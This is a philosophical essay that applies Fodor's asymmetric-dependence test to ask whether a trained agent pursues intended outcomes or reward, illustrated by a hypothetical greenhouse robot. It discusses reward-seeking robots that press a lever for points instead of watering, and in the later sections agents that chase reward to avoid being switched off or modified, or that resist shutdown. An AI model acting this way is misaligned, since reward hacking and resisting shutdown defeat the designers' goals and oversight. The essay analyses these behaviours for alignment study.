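# Does an agent's goal concern outcomes or reward? The asymmetric-dependence test

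## The disjunction problem and Fodor's solution

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring what it does. The machine tries an action and receives a number, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the machine so that actions that earned high rewards become more frequent. Designers choose the reward to mark the outcome, which is the state of the world they want, and they set up a grader to do the scoring. This training can produce an agent (a system that picks its actions in pursuit of a goal) whose record doesn't settle what its goal is. The goal may be the outcome, or it may be the reward, with the outcome only a way to get it.

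Suppose a robot tends a greenhouse. Whenever it waters a plant, a sensor in the pot detects the moisture and a counter goes up by one point. The watered plant is the outcome, the point is the reward, and the sensor and counter together are the grader. After enough training, the robot waters every dry plant it finds. Its goal may be watered plants, with the points as a by-product, or it may be points, with watering as the way to get them. Its goal could also be to get either a watered plant or a point, which sounds perverse but fits the robot's behavior just as well. As long as every watering brings a point and nothing else does, robots with these three goals would behave alike, and we could tell them apart only by making them choose between the plant and the point.

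Philosophers of mind encountered a puzzle with a similar structure in the 1980s. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor named it the disjunction problem and, a few years later, proposed solving it by asking which causal connection depends on which. He wanted to explain what makes a thought of a dog a thought of a dog. But philosophers usually intend such theories to cover desires and hopes as well as beliefs, as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*. If philosophers are right to do so, then what a desire is for and what a belief is about need the same sort of explanation.

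### Why a simple causal theory leaves no room for error

Suppose the firing of a particular group of neurons is a thinker's mental symbol for dogs. Philosophers write the symbol with quotation marks, "X", and the thing it stands for without them, X. According to the simple causal theory, "X" means X because Xs cause "X"s. In this example, the firing is about dogs because seeing a dog causes it.

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, thought that some causal theory of this kind was the best hope for explaining representation. Causation, like representation, has a direction and can hold between particular things. The traditional rival theory, that a symbol represents whatever it resembles, fails because resemblance is symmetric and because a thought about *this* tiger represents only that animal, even if other tigers look exactly like it. Causation is also a natural relation, which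 mattered to Fodor because he wanted a naturalistic theory. He sought a statement of the form "R represents S if and only if C", where C contains no words such as "means", "refers to" or "intends", because using them would assume what he had set out to explain.

People sometimes think false things, but Fodor argues that they couldn't if a symbol's cause determined what has to be the case for the symbol to be true. Only actual states of affairs can cause anything, so whenever the symbol occurs, its cause must have obtained. Since that cause is also what has to be the case for the symbol to be true, the symbol is true every time it occurs.

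Fodor argued that a causal theorist can't make room for error by treating some causes as exceptions, though this is the natural repair. Suppose dogs usually cause the symbol "X", but one evening a fox at the far end of a field causes it. On this account, "X" means dog, so the thinker has made a mistake. Fodor replied that the theorist isn't entitled to assume that "X" means dog. If a symbol represents whatever its occurrences correlate with, the best candidate is "dog or fox", because "X" correlates better with the presence of either animal than with the presence of dogs alone or foxes alone. The thinker was therefore right about the fox, and the theory again leaves no room for error. This is the disjunction problem. Cummins (1989), in *Covariance II*, observed that any reason a simple causal theorist has for thinking that a symbol misrepresents something is a better reason for thinking that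 the theorist has misdescribed what the symbol means.

The problem arises even if no fox has ever turned up. A causal theory also counts correlations that *would* hold, so if a fox at dusk would set off "X", dog-or-fox is already the better candidate for what "X" means. Fodor noted that Fred Dretske, one of the two causal theorists he was criticising, accepted this. On Dretske's view, someone who lives among two lookalike liquids but learns the concept of water from samples of only one has a concept that covers both. The greenhouse robot is in a similar position if the plant and the point always came together in its training.

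In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Adams and Aizawa sort the standard examples of unwanted causes into four kinds. The first is lookalikes, such as foxes in poor light and stuffed or papier-mâché dogs. The second is direct interference with the brain by LSD, a tumour or a microelectrode. Any of these might make the right neurons fire, but nobody wants to conclude that the thought of a dog is partly a thought of microelectrodes. The third is questions. Asking someone what sort of animal has the name Fido will bring dogs to mind, but the resulting thought is about dogs, not the question. Adams and Aizawa add that this case separates the disjunction problem from the problem of error, which writers often treat as the same, because a person who thinks of dogs on hearing the question has made no mistake.

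The last kind of cause consists of the intermediate steps between a dog and the thought of it. Light from the dog forms an image on the retina, and the image triggers the later steps that lead to "X". Whenever seeing a dog causes "X", a retinal image is the nearer cause, so a theory has to explain why "X" means dog and not retinal image of a dog. This kind of cause matters most for goals because a point on a counter is related to a watered plant roughly as the image is related to the dog. It also turned out to be a serious difficulty for Fodor's own theory.

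### Fodor's first answer

In 1984, before he had the idea of asymmetric dependence, Fodor rejected Dretske's suggestion that a learning period fixes what a symbol means and appealed to function instead.

He gave the example of a voltmeter with corroded terminals, which may read zero while a voltage is present. The reading means "no voltage" and is wrong. It does not mean "no voltage or corroded terminals", because people built the device to register voltage. By contrast, the diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies slightly with both the air temperature and the owner's body temperature. There is no basis for saying which temperature the diameter represents and which merely interferes, because the coin is not there to measure either one. Fodor concluded that intuitions about misrepresentation are firm only where something has a purpose.

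But voltmeters get their purpose from human intentions, which a naturalistic theory can't appeal to. So Fodor appealed to natural functions, such as the heart's, and supposed that the mechanisms that produce beliefs have them too. A symbol would then mean whatever causes it when these mechanisms work normally. Fodor acknowledged the drawback that any belief formed while the mechanisms are working normally has to be true, but he thought it was acceptable.

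By the time of his book *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor had changed his mind. Natural selection favours what is useful, and false beliefs are sometimes useful, as when a little wishful thinking may help an animal. Fodor also could not describe the best conditions for forming beliefs in a way that held for every symbol. Some things are best seen from close up and others from a distance, so anyone who sets out the best conditions for a given symbol must already know what the symbol represents. He wanted an account of error that used neither purposes nor ideal conditions.

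### The three conditions

The account he came to is that the causes of a symbol are not all on the same footing. One of them is basic, and the rest work only because it does. Fodor published several versions. Adams and Aizawa reduce the core of them to three conditions, on which "X" means X if:

1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
2. whenever things of some other kind, Y, actually cause "X"s, and do so because they are Ys, that connection depends asymmetrically on the connection between Xs and "X"s;
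3. the dependence in the second condition is synchronic, which is to say that it holds at a single time, whatever the order in which the connections arose.

Hilary Putnam, a critic of the theory, explains in *A Theory of Reference* (1992) that by "law" in the first condition Fodor meant a rough generalisation of the kind found in sciences such as geology. An example is that, other things being equal, rocks of one stratum lie below rocks of another. This statement has exceptions, but it still supports conclusions about what would happen in cases that nobody has observed. "Dogs cause 'X's" is a law of this kind, so it does not imply that every dog sets off the symbol in everyone who passes.

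One connection depends asymmetrically on another when the first would vanish without the second, but the second would survive without the first. So condition 2 comes down to a pair of claims about what would happen if things were different, which philosophers call counterfactuals. For dogs and foxes they are:

- if dogs did not cause "X"s, foxes would not cause them either;
- if foxes did not cause "X"s, dogs still would.

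Why should anyone believe them? A fox at dusk sets off "X" because it looks like a dog, and the look of a dog sets off "X". Cummins, who tells the same story about shrews and mice, describes the shrew as poaching on a route that belongs to the mouse. Now suppose that the look of a dog no longer set off the symbol. Dogs would lose their hold on "X", and foxes would lose theirs at the same stroke, since they had no other. That gives the first counterfactual. For the second, suppose that the thinker learns to tell foxes from dogs, by the brush and the narrow muzzle perhaps. Foxes stop setting off "X", and dogs carry on as before. The fox connection needs the dog connection and gets nothing like the same need in return. (The two suppositions cut the route at different places, and a good deal turns on whether that is fair.)

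"X" does not mean dog-or-fox, because the law that dogs or foxes cause "X"s depends on the law that dogs do. Adams and Aizawa apply the same test to this disjunctive law. If the law for dogs were broken, the disjunctive law would fail too, since foxes cause "X"s only because dogs do. But if the disjunctive law were broken by removing foxes from it, dogs could still cause "X"s. "X" therefore means dog, and an "X" caused by the fox in the field is a mistake.

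Some symbols do have disjunctive meanings, and the test allows for them. Imagine a vet who studies a parasite that lives in both dogs and foxes, and who has a single mental symbol for its hosts. Dogs set it off, and so do foxes that she recognises as foxes. If she came to believe that one of the two species was immune, the other would still set it off. Neither connection depends on the other. As Cummins says of disjunctive concepts generally, the two are on a par, and the symbol means the disjunction. Fodor's proposal improves most clearly on a theory of correlations in cases like this. Dogs and foxes could be correlated with the symbol in the same way for the vet and for the person squinting across the field, but the pattern of dependence would differ.

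The same solution handles questions and pictures. The question about Fido brings "X" to mind only because dogs already set off "X". Putnam's example is the word "cat", which people utter when they see cats and also when they see pictures of cats. Putnam explains on Fodor's behalf that if cats did not prompt the word, this would most likely be because it stood for something else, and then pictures of cats would not prompt it either. Judging a counterfactual this way means finding the situation that differs least from the actual one while making the "if" clause true, and asking what else is true there. Philosophers call such situations the nearest possible worlds.

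Asymmetric dependence also occurs outside philosophy. Fodor's everyday example, which appears in Lancaster University's course notes *Fodor*, compares naming people with paging them. A hotel can page Ms Jones by calling out "Jones" only because people use that word as her name, but it would still be her name if hotels stopped paging people.

### Why the dependence must hold at a single time

The claim that foxes cause "X"s *only because* dogs do can suggest that the connection with dogs came first and the connection with foxes developed from it. Fodor needed to rule out this historical reading, and Adams and Aizawa, reporting his 1987 discussion, use Pavlov's dogs to explain why.

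Food makes a dog salivate. If a bell rings before each meal, the bell eventually makes the dog salivate too. The bell has this effect only because food already had it, and food's effect never depended on the bell. If dependence were a matter of history, salivation would pass the test, because a law connects it with food and its other cause depends asymmetrically on food. Salivation would then mean food, and a dog that salivated at a bell would be misrepresenting the bell as food. This is clearly wrong, because although salivation may be a sign of food, as smoke is a sign of fire, a sign of that kind is not a thought and cannot be mistaken.

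On the synchronic reading, the bell's effect depends on the effect of food only if it would vanish at the same instant if food stopped causing salivation now. Conditioning doesn't guarantee this. The dog learned to salivate at the bell because it already salivated at food, but once learned, the response to the bell may well persist for a time without the response to food. A dog that suddenly stopped salivating at food could therefore still salivate at the bell. So the case does not meet the third condition, and the theory gives salivation no meaning.

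History can also mislead in the other direction. Adams and Aizawa imagine someone who learns to apply "X" to dogs purely by watching foxes. This would be an unusual way to learn, but it is possible, and the connection with dogs would then depend on the connection with foxes. A historical test would imply that "X" means fox. In a more elaborate case from Cummins, the children of a tribe must learn to catch mice, because the tribe needs a potion that can be made only with mice. Mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews, and a girl called Broomhilda grows up without ever seeing a mouse. The tribe would not have shown her shrews if not for mice, and without the shrews she would have no symbol for mice, so each connection depends on the other in the history of her symbol. Cummins reports that Fodor replies to such cases by setting the history aside and holding that the thinker's present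 dispositions settle which connection is primary, however she learned the symbol.

The theory distinguishes how a connection came about, through learning or training, from what sustains it now. Only what sustains it now bears on meaning, and to identify that, one has to consider what would happen if some part of the present arrangement failed.

### From 1987 to 1990

Fodor offered his conditions as sufficient for meaning, not necessary. In *Psychosemantics*, he started from what he called the crude causal theory, on which a symbol expresses a property if it is a law that all instances of the property, and nothing else, cause the symbol. Both parts of this condition are too strong. Foxes can also cause "X"s, and asymmetric dependence was his answer to that problem. Nor do all horses cause "X"s, since the horses of ancient Athens never caused a thought in anybody now alive. Fodor therefore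 weakened this part to a claim about what horses would do in suitable circumstances. He also stopped looking for conditions that every meaningful symbol must meet. He needed only conditions that some symbols could plausibly meet, because that would show that meaning can arise from purely natural facts.

*A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990) gives a fuller list of conditions, which Mariano sets out as four clauses in *Double Disjunctivitis*, a paper for the World Congress of Philosophy. The law and the asymmetric dependence remain, with "synchronically" now part of the asymmetric-dependence clause. One of the new clauses requires that Xs have actually caused some "X"s, so a symbol can no longer mean horse if no horse has ever caused it. The 1987 version allowed this, provided that horses would cause the symbol in the right circumstances.

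The other new clause is that things other than Xs must actually have caused some "X"s. Without this clause, an effect with only one kind of cause would trivially satisfy the condition about other causes, since it has none, and many effects in nature would therefore mean their causes. Fodor called the view that everything means something pansemanticism, and he wanted to avoid it. He took robustness to be distinctive of meaning, in that all sorts of things can prompt the thought of a cow and it is still a thought of a cow.

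Fodor also had to say more about the counterfactuals after the philosopher Ned Block objected that the sound or shape "cow" could have been a word for trees. In a possible world where it is, trees prompt the word and cows do not, so the connection with trees does not seem to depend on the connection with cows. Fodor answered that his claim holds only if all else is equal. Block's world requires two separate changes, breaking the word's connection with cows and creating one with trees. A world with only the first change is nearer to the actual one, and in that world trees do not prompt the word. Mariano regards this as a substantial modification of the theory. It at least clarifies that the test concerns the smallest change that would break a connection, so an imagined case that also adds a new connection does not count against it.

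Adams and Aizawa also note, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Fodor explained how his theory escapes the disjunction problem in one way in 1987 and in another in 1990. They add that their own explanation, which appeals to breaking the disjunctive law, matches neither exactly. Fodor's aim changed less than his wording did, and Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, still describe the later version as an attempt at conditions "both sufficient and naturalistic", though they think it fails.

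The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so they settle the meaning of a symbol that meets them and leave open the meaning of one that does not. No unicorn has ever caused a thought, so the symbol for unicorns cannot satisfy the 1990 clause about actual causes. It does not follow that the symbol means nothing, or that it means horses or pictures in storybooks. It gets its meaning in some way that these conditions do not describe.

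## The case for the test: which disposition depends on which

Fodor asked what causes a thought, but a goal shows in what an agent brings about, so his conditions need some changes before they fit the greenhouse robot. Philosophers since Elizabeth Anscombe have called this a difference in direction of fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) compares a belief to a statement, which is true if it matches the world, and a desire to a command, which someone carries out by changing the world to match it. If the robot believes that a dry plant is wet, it ought to drop the belief, but if it wants the dry plant to be wet, it ought to fetch water.

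No published work seems to apply Fodor's theory to the goals of AI systems. Extending it from thoughts to goals is therefore an inference from his conditions, and the greenhouse calculations are an invented illustration.

### Two dispositions in place of two causes

In Fodor's problem, either of two kinds of animal can set off the symbol "X". Similarly, an agent can choose an option because it believes the option will bring about the outcome, or because it believes the option will bring about reward. The tendency to choose for the first reason is an outcome-directed disposition, and the tendency to choose for the second is a reward-directed disposition. Fodor's question then becomes whether beliefs about reward influence the agent's choices only because beliefs about the outcome do, or the other way round.

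These definitions borrow from the most widely held theory of desire, on which to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Without the reference to belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter, and a robot with a leaking tank would count as wanting a wet floor. Even with it, the theory has a known weakness. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and whose nerves then make her serve that way. She is disposed to do what she believes will bring about a double fault, but she doesn't want one. Other philosophers define desire by pleasure or attention, and Timothy Schroeder identifies it with a kind of learning, so that a creature unable to move could still have desires. Anyone who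 holds one of these views can treat an agent's choices as evidence of its goal, but not as what having the goal consists in.

Fodor's conditions, as Adams and Aizawa give them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also restrict which causes count. Foxes count only if they set off the symbol *because* they are foxes. Goals need the same restriction. While every watering earns a point, a robot that cares only about plants keeps choosing an option that it believes will earn a point, but this belief makes no difference to its choice. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, but he would have lit the fire even if her car had been somewhere else. So an agent has a reward-directed disposition only if believing that an option will bring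 reward makes the agent more inclined to choose it.

Now the dependence itself. An agent's reward-directed disposition depends asymmetrically on its outcome-directed disposition if both of these counterfactuals are true of the agent as it is now:

1. if it were not disposed to choose what it believes will bring about the outcome, it would not be disposed to choose what it believes will bring about reward;
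2. if it were not disposed to choose what it believes will bring about reward, it would still be disposed to choose what it believes will bring about the outcome.

"As it is now" makes the dependence synchronic, meaning that it holds between the agent's current dispositions, however the agent acquired them. A robot may have learned to water plants only because watering earned points, and may now be disposed to water them without earning any. Fodor's reply to Block applies here too. When we test whether the robot's interest in points would survive the loss of its interest in plants, we may not give it a new interest in points and count that as survival.

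The test concerns an agent's standing goal, not the aim of each separate act. In his lecture in the Gifford Archives, Putnam makes a similar distinction about words. Someone who points at a statue and says "cat" may well be referring to the statue on that occasion, but Fodor wanted to know the word's basic meaning. Similarly, a robot that reaches for a lever to get a point is seeking a point at that moment, but points may or may not be its standing goal.

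### Four verdicts

Each disposition either depends on the other or does not, which gives four possible results:

- If the reward-directed disposition depends on the outcome-directed one, and not the reverse, the goal is the outcome. The agent pursues reward as a way to get something else.
- If the outcome-directed disposition depends on the reward-directed one, and not the reverse, the goal is reward.
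- If neither depends on the other, the agent has two goals. It is in the position of the vet whose symbol for a parasite's hosts covers both dogs and foxes.
- If each depends on the other, there is no verdict.

Adams and Aizawa describe a real case of mutual dependence that caused trouble for Fodor. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but for a long time nobody could tell them apart. Whatever stopped jadeite from triggering someone's symbol for jade would then have stopped nephrite too, and vice versa, so on Fodor's conditions the symbol meant neither mineral. It did not mean jade in general either, since its connection with jade would have been lost whenever its connection with either mineral was.

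A robot could be in this state. Suppose it has no camera and can learn that a plant is wet only from the counter. It has a single internal signal for "the plant is wet" and "the counter went up", and it treats them as one event. If it lost its tendency to pursue either one, it would lose the other tendency too. This robot does not have two goals, because it cannot consider having one without the other. If somebody fitted a camera, the robot might come to distinguish the plant being wet from the counter going up, and the test might then give a result. That result would apply to the robot with the camera. It would not show what the goal had been all along, because the dependence has to hold at a single time.

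### The greenhouse robot in four trials

Some arithmetic makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that the robot scores each option by

value = a·O + b·R − cost,

where O is the number of plants that it expects to gain water if it takes the option, R is the number of points that it expects, and a and b are the amounts by which it wants a watered plant and a point for their own sake. It takes the option with the highest value, one per trial, and does nothing if every option has a value below zero. Watering a plant costs 0.2. The counter also has a lever on its side, and pressing it adds a point without any water. That costs 0.1.

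Four robots differ in their weights (a, b). The outcome agent has (1, 0) and the reward agent has (0, 1). The two mixed agents want both the outcome and the reward, with weights (0.6, 0.4) for the outcome-leaning one and (0.4, 0.6) for the reward-leaning one. The table shows what each robot does, with the values in brackets.

| Robot (a, b) | Watering earns a point, no lever | Watering earns nothing, no lever | Only the lever | Conflict: unpaid watering or the lever |
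|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome agent (1, 0) | waters (0.8) | waters (0.8) | does nothing (−0.1) | waters (0.8 against −0.1) |
| Reward agent (0, 1) | waters (0.8) | does nothing (−0.2) | presses (0.9) | presses (0.9 against −0.2) |
| Outcome-leaning (0.6, 0.4) | waters (0.8) | waters (0.4) | presses (0.3) | waters (0.4 against 0.3) |
| Reward-leaning (0.4, 0.6) | waters (0.8) | waters (0.2) | presses (0.5) | presses (0.5 against 0.2) |

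When watering earns a point and there is no lever, the four robots do the same thing and give it the same value, because each robot's two weights add up to 1 and it always gets the plant and the point together. An observer could not tell them apart, however long they watched. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that as long as the grader rewards what the designers intended, a language model that seeks the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that seeks the intended result.

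A conflict trial makes the robot choose between an option that brings only the plant and one that brings only the point. The outcome-leaning robot waters, just as the outcome agent does, and the reward-leaning robot presses, just as the reward agent does. Philosophers commonly define the strength of desires by such choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one desire is stronger than another if the agent is disposed to act on it when it believes that it can satisfy either but not both, all else being equal. A conflict trial therefore shows which desire is stronger, but not whether the agent has the weaker one at all.

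The conflict trial in the greenhouse is also slightly biased toward pressing the lever, which carries a penalty of 0.1, while watering carries a penalty of 0.2. A robot waters only if a − 0.2 is greater than b − 0.1, so it has to value the plant over 0.1 more than the point. A robot that valued each at 0.5 would press the lever, and an experimenter who judged it only by that choice would mistake it for a reward agent.

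The two middle trials distinguish the mixed robots from the single-goal agents, which the conflict trial can't do. The outcome agent waters for no points and leaves the lever alone, the reward agent does the opposite, and both mixed robots water without points and press the lever without plants. Each disposition in the mixed robots therefore persists when the other has nothing to work on, so by this test each robot has two goals. Adding the conflict trial shows which disposition is stronger, so all four rows of the table differ.

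The effort an action takes can hide a desire. The robot waters without earning a point only if a is above 0.2, and presses the lever only if b is above 0.1, so a robot with weights (0.95, 0.05) would pass for a pure outcome agent. A robot with weights (0.15, 0.08) is a harder case. It waters when watering earns a point, since 0.15 + 0.08 − 0.2 = 0.03, but it won't water without the point or press the lever alone. Its two desires look mutually dependent only because neither is strong enough by itself to outweigh the effort. Ward and colleagues give a human example. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, wants her friends to think well of her and values the tax deduction, but she would rather keep the money if she had only one of these reasons. If watering and pressing each took only 0.05 of effort, the robot with weak desires would do either one for its own sake, while a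 robot that confuses the plant with the point would still have only one thing to pursue.

Another possibility, though an odd one, is a robot whose goal is to get either a watered plant or a point. Suppose that having either is worth 1 to it and having both is worth no more. It waters in the first two trials (0.8), presses when there is only the lever (0.9), and presses in the conflict trial. These results match the reward-leaning robot's row exactly. The dependence test classifies both robots as having two goals, since neither disposition depends on the other. To tell them apart, one could let each robot press the lever and then offer it a plant to water for no points. The reward-leaning robot waters the plant because it gains another 0.2 by doing so. The other robot already has what it wants, so watering would only leave it worse off.

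### An outcome agent that presses the lever

The outcome agent in the table makes the test look better than it is. This agent has no reward-directed disposition, so the first counterfactual is trivially true, since a disposition the agent lacks cannot survive the loss of its outcome-directed one. Fodor's 1990 clause about other causes guards against the same difficulty, and by the same reasoning the outcome agent worth testing is one that also pursues reward.

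Suppose the greenhouse's owner reads the counter every evening. The robot believes she tosses a coin for each point and, on heads, waters a plant in a bed the robot can't reach. A point now gives a 0.5 chance of a watered plant. For the outcome agent, pressing the lever is worth 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 − 0.1, or 0.4, so it presses. Someone who saw it alone with the lever would mistake it for a mixed agent or a reward agent.

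Then the outcome agent learns that the owner has stopped tossing coins. The value of pressing the lever falls to −0.1, so it stops pressing, but it still waters any plant it can reach, which is worth 0.8 each time. The reward agent learns the same thing and keeps pressing, because pressing is worth 0.9 to it. The mixed robots also keep pressing, with values of 0.3 and 0.5. Only the outcome agent was pressing for the sake of the plants, which is why it stopped pressing but kept watering.

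The news about the owner removed a belief, whereas the first counterfactual removes a disposition. In this simple robot, the two changes have the same effect. If p is the chance that a point brings a plant water, pressing is worth pa + b − 0.1. A robot that didn't care about plants would have a = 0, and one that saw no connection between points and plants would have p = 0. Either way, pressing is worth b − 0.1. This equivalence helps experimenters, who can often change what an agent believes but can seldom delete one of its desires. In agents with more complicated internals, the two changes might give different results.

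The reward agent shows the opposite dependence. If watering an unlinked plant earns a point with probability q, watering is worth a + qb − 0.2. For the reward agent, this is 0.8 when every watering earns a point and −0.2 when none does. The agent has a real outcome-directed disposition, since it seeks out dry plants and waters them, but that disposition depends entirely on the reward–outcome link, the connection by which one brings about the other.

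An agent can also want a thing in both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a father who desires his child's welfare partly for the child's own sake and partly because he would lose sleep if the child were doing badly. While the outcome-leaning robot trusts the owner, pressing the lever is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.1 to it, or 0.6. When it stops trusting the owner, the value halves to 0.3, and it still presses. On the all-or-nothing wording of the counterfactuals, the robot counts as having two goals, which seems right. But if the lever were stiff, and the effort of pressing it subtracted 0.45 instead of 0.1, the robot would press while it trusted the owner (0.25) and stop afterwards (−0.05), just as the outcome agent would, so the test is fairer with a lever that is easy to press.

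### Why choices alone don't separate means from ends

Enough conflict trials might seem able to replace the dependence test. Decision theorists have proved that a large set of pairwise preferences, if they are minimally rational, determines how strongly an agent prefers each thing. One could vary the cost of watering and see when each robot switches to the lever. The outcome-leaning robot, with no belief about coins, gives up unpaid watering for the lever once watering costs more than 0.3, while the pure outcome agent never does. So a series of choices can distinguish a mixed agent from a pure one even where a single choice can't.

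It fails for the outcome agent that believes in the owner's coin. If watering carries a penalty of 0.7, watering is worth 0.3 to this robot and pressing is worth 0.4. It leaves the dry plant in front of it and takes the point, although it cares only about plants. (Given its belief, this is not a true conflict trial, since the point may bring a plant water.) A robot with weights (1, 0.5) and no belief about coins also values watering at 0.3 and pressing at 0.4, and the two robots' values match at every other penalty. Until the belief changes, no number of choices can distinguish a robot that wants points for themselves from one that wants them for the sake of plants.

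Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study this ambiguity in AI systems that try to learn what a person wants. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables better, or she may hate them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. A common way of learning from such choices assumes that people compare only the immediate rewards of the options, but people also consider what each option will lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that, when the comparisons are between single steps from the same starting point and link all the possible situations, the learner treats the whole long-run value of a situation as its reward. The proof assumes unlimited data, so more choices of the same kind would not help.

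They also give an example of how much can go wrong. An agent spends most of its time in a common state that is worth nothing. It can move from there to a stepping stone, which has a reward of −1, and then to a goal worth a large amount M, after which it returns to the common state for a long wait. If M = 100 and the average wait is 100 steps, an agent that keeps going round averages about 0.97 a step. But if the learned reward wrongly gives the stepping stone a value of M/20, or 5, the agent will stay there for ever, because staying scores 5 a step and going round scores only about 1. Its true reward is then −1 a step, the worst possible result. A robot that wanted points for themselves, when its designers wanted them only as a step towards watered plants, could end up standing at the lever in much the same way.

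### The ordinary test of ends and means

People use a similar test on one another. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, illustrate it with two colleagues, Suzie and Frank. One morning Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive to Frank, who has money. Frank wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. He can't tell from that morning alone because, as Batson and Shaw put it, he has "one equation with two unknowns". After lunch Suzie gets two concert tickets in the post from her father, walks coolly past Frank and invites John. Frank now knows that she was after the concert. Similarly, we can learn whether a student was interested in the subject or only in the grade by seeing how much of the interest remains once the grades are in.

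Their definition of an ultimate goal describes what such cases have in common. An agent that wants something only as a means will bypass it when there is an easier way to the end, and will lose interest in it if the end arrives by itself. It can't bypass an ultimate goal. If the reward agent gets a lever while watering still earns points, it abandons the plants to save 0.1 in effort. The outcome agent and both mixed robots keep watering because all three want the plant at least partly for itself, and the lever doesn't let them bypass it.

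Batson and Shaw also point out that pleasure can follow from reaching a goal without being the goal, since getting what one wants usually brings pleasure, whatever one wanted. This answers some philosophers who concluded that people who help a friend must do it for the pleasure they generally feel afterwards. Likewise, the fact that watering always brings a point is poor evidence that the robot waters for points.

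The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* uses practical reasoning to distinguish instrumental desires from ultimate ones. In practical reasoning, a desire and a belief together lead to a further desire. For example, someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street comes to want to go there. Instrumental desires are those that such reasoning has "produced or sustained", and all other desires are ultimate.

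Under the synchronic test, a desire is instrumental only if practical reasoning sustains it now. A miser may have started saving for what money could buy and may now love the money itself. By the encyclopedia's wording, his desire is still instrumental because practical reasoning produced it, even though it no longer sustains it. But he would go on hoarding money even if he learned tomorrow that it would never buy anything again. The dependence test fits this behavior better, because it classes money as something he wants for itself. The opposite can also happen, when a liking that arose in some other way now persists only because its object is useful. In both cases, what sustains the desire now is the better guide to how the agent will act when circumstances change.

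Batson and his colleagues carried out the ordinary test on people in a series of experiments about altruism. In a 1981 experiment, students watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks that distressed her. The experimenters offered each student the chance to take her place. They told some that if they declined, they would have to watch eight more rounds, and told others that they could leave. Someone who wants only to end her own discomfort should leave when leaving is easy. Students who felt little empathy with Elaine mostly did this. Those who felt strong empathy were willing to help whether or not they could leave, as expected if they wanted Elaine's suffering to stop for its own sake.

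The experiment is meant to separate helping Elaine from feeling better, so it works only if participants believe they can feel better without helping her. Critics replied that people with strong empathy might have expected the thought of Elaine to trouble them after they left. If so, they didn't see leaving as an escape and may still have helped for the sake of relief. Similarly, telling the robot that its owner has stopped tossing coins is useful only if the robot believes it. In another version, the experimenters described the shocks as clearly painful, and then even people with strong empathy tended to leave when they could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this doesn't refute altruism, since a real desire to help can lose to a stronger desire to avoid pain. People with both desires would be like the mixed agent in the conflict trial.

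### Filling in instead of cutting

One can also guarantee one of the goods instead of cutting a connection. Ward and colleagues define intention in this way. Roughly, an agent intends to bring about a result by acting if it would be just as happy with some other action that was also guaranteed to bring about the result. Alice waters her plants because it makes them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth.

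This definition makes intention broader than a goal. Suppose that somebody else is sure to water the plant. The outcome agent can then get 1 by standing idle instead of 0.8 by working. So can the reward agent, because the sensor in the pot will register the water whoever pours it. Both robots therefore intend the plant to have water. Ward and colleagues want results of this kind. Their coffee-fetching robot intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off, since each of these is a step towards the coffee. Now suppose instead that the point is guaranteed but nobody else will water the plant. The reward agent stands idle, while the outcome agent still waters the plant, because 0.8 is better than nothing. So the definition does separate the pure agents, but only if it is applied to the point as well as to the plant.

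It also supports inferring goals from behavior, as any such test must. Ward and colleagues define intention in two ways, first by what the agent believes and wants, and then by what an observer would see the agent do if circumstances changed. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that does the best it can under every such change and alters its behavior only when it gains by doing so. The greenhouse robots are such agents by construction. A trained system may keep some habits even when it would gain by dropping them, and an unchanged choice would then be weaker evidence of its goal.

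### Goals that nobody thought to compare

The test compares only the proposed goals, and the agent's actual goal may not be among them. Suppose a robot cares about neither plants nor points but wants to stay on, and believes its owner switches off any robot with a low score. It waters plants for the points. It would stop if watering earned none, but it would keep seeking points if it could no longer water anything. By the definitions, its outcome-directed disposition depends on its reward-directed one and not the reverse, so of the two candidates, its goal is reward. Yet it would lose all interest in points if it learned that the owner never looks at the counter.

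Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seekers, which want reward or the grader's approval for its own sake, from instrumental ones, which seek approval to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding modification. The robot that fears being switched off and the outcome agent that presses the lever for the sake of the owner's coin are both instrumental, but they want the points for different reasons. To find out which reason an agent has, one has to run the comparison again with staying switched on as a candidate goal. Batson and Shaw make listing the possible goals the first step of their method, and they note that Frank could suspect Suzie's motive only because he had thought of the concert.

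Even a list of candidate goals that looks complete has to describe them at some level of detail. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises this as a problem for any attempt to infer goals from behavior or internal states, since it is unclear how to tell a system directed towards one goal from one directed towards a more finely specified goal. The paper concludes that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. The problem doesn't require so strong a conclusion, because whether a robot would press the lever after losing its faith in the owner is a fact about the robot, regardless of who asks. But the person asking does choose the candidates. An outcome agent, whose goal is that the plants have water, would behave the same in all four trials as a robot whose goal is that *it* waters them. They would behave differently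 only if a neighbor offered to do the watering, which the outcome agent would allow.

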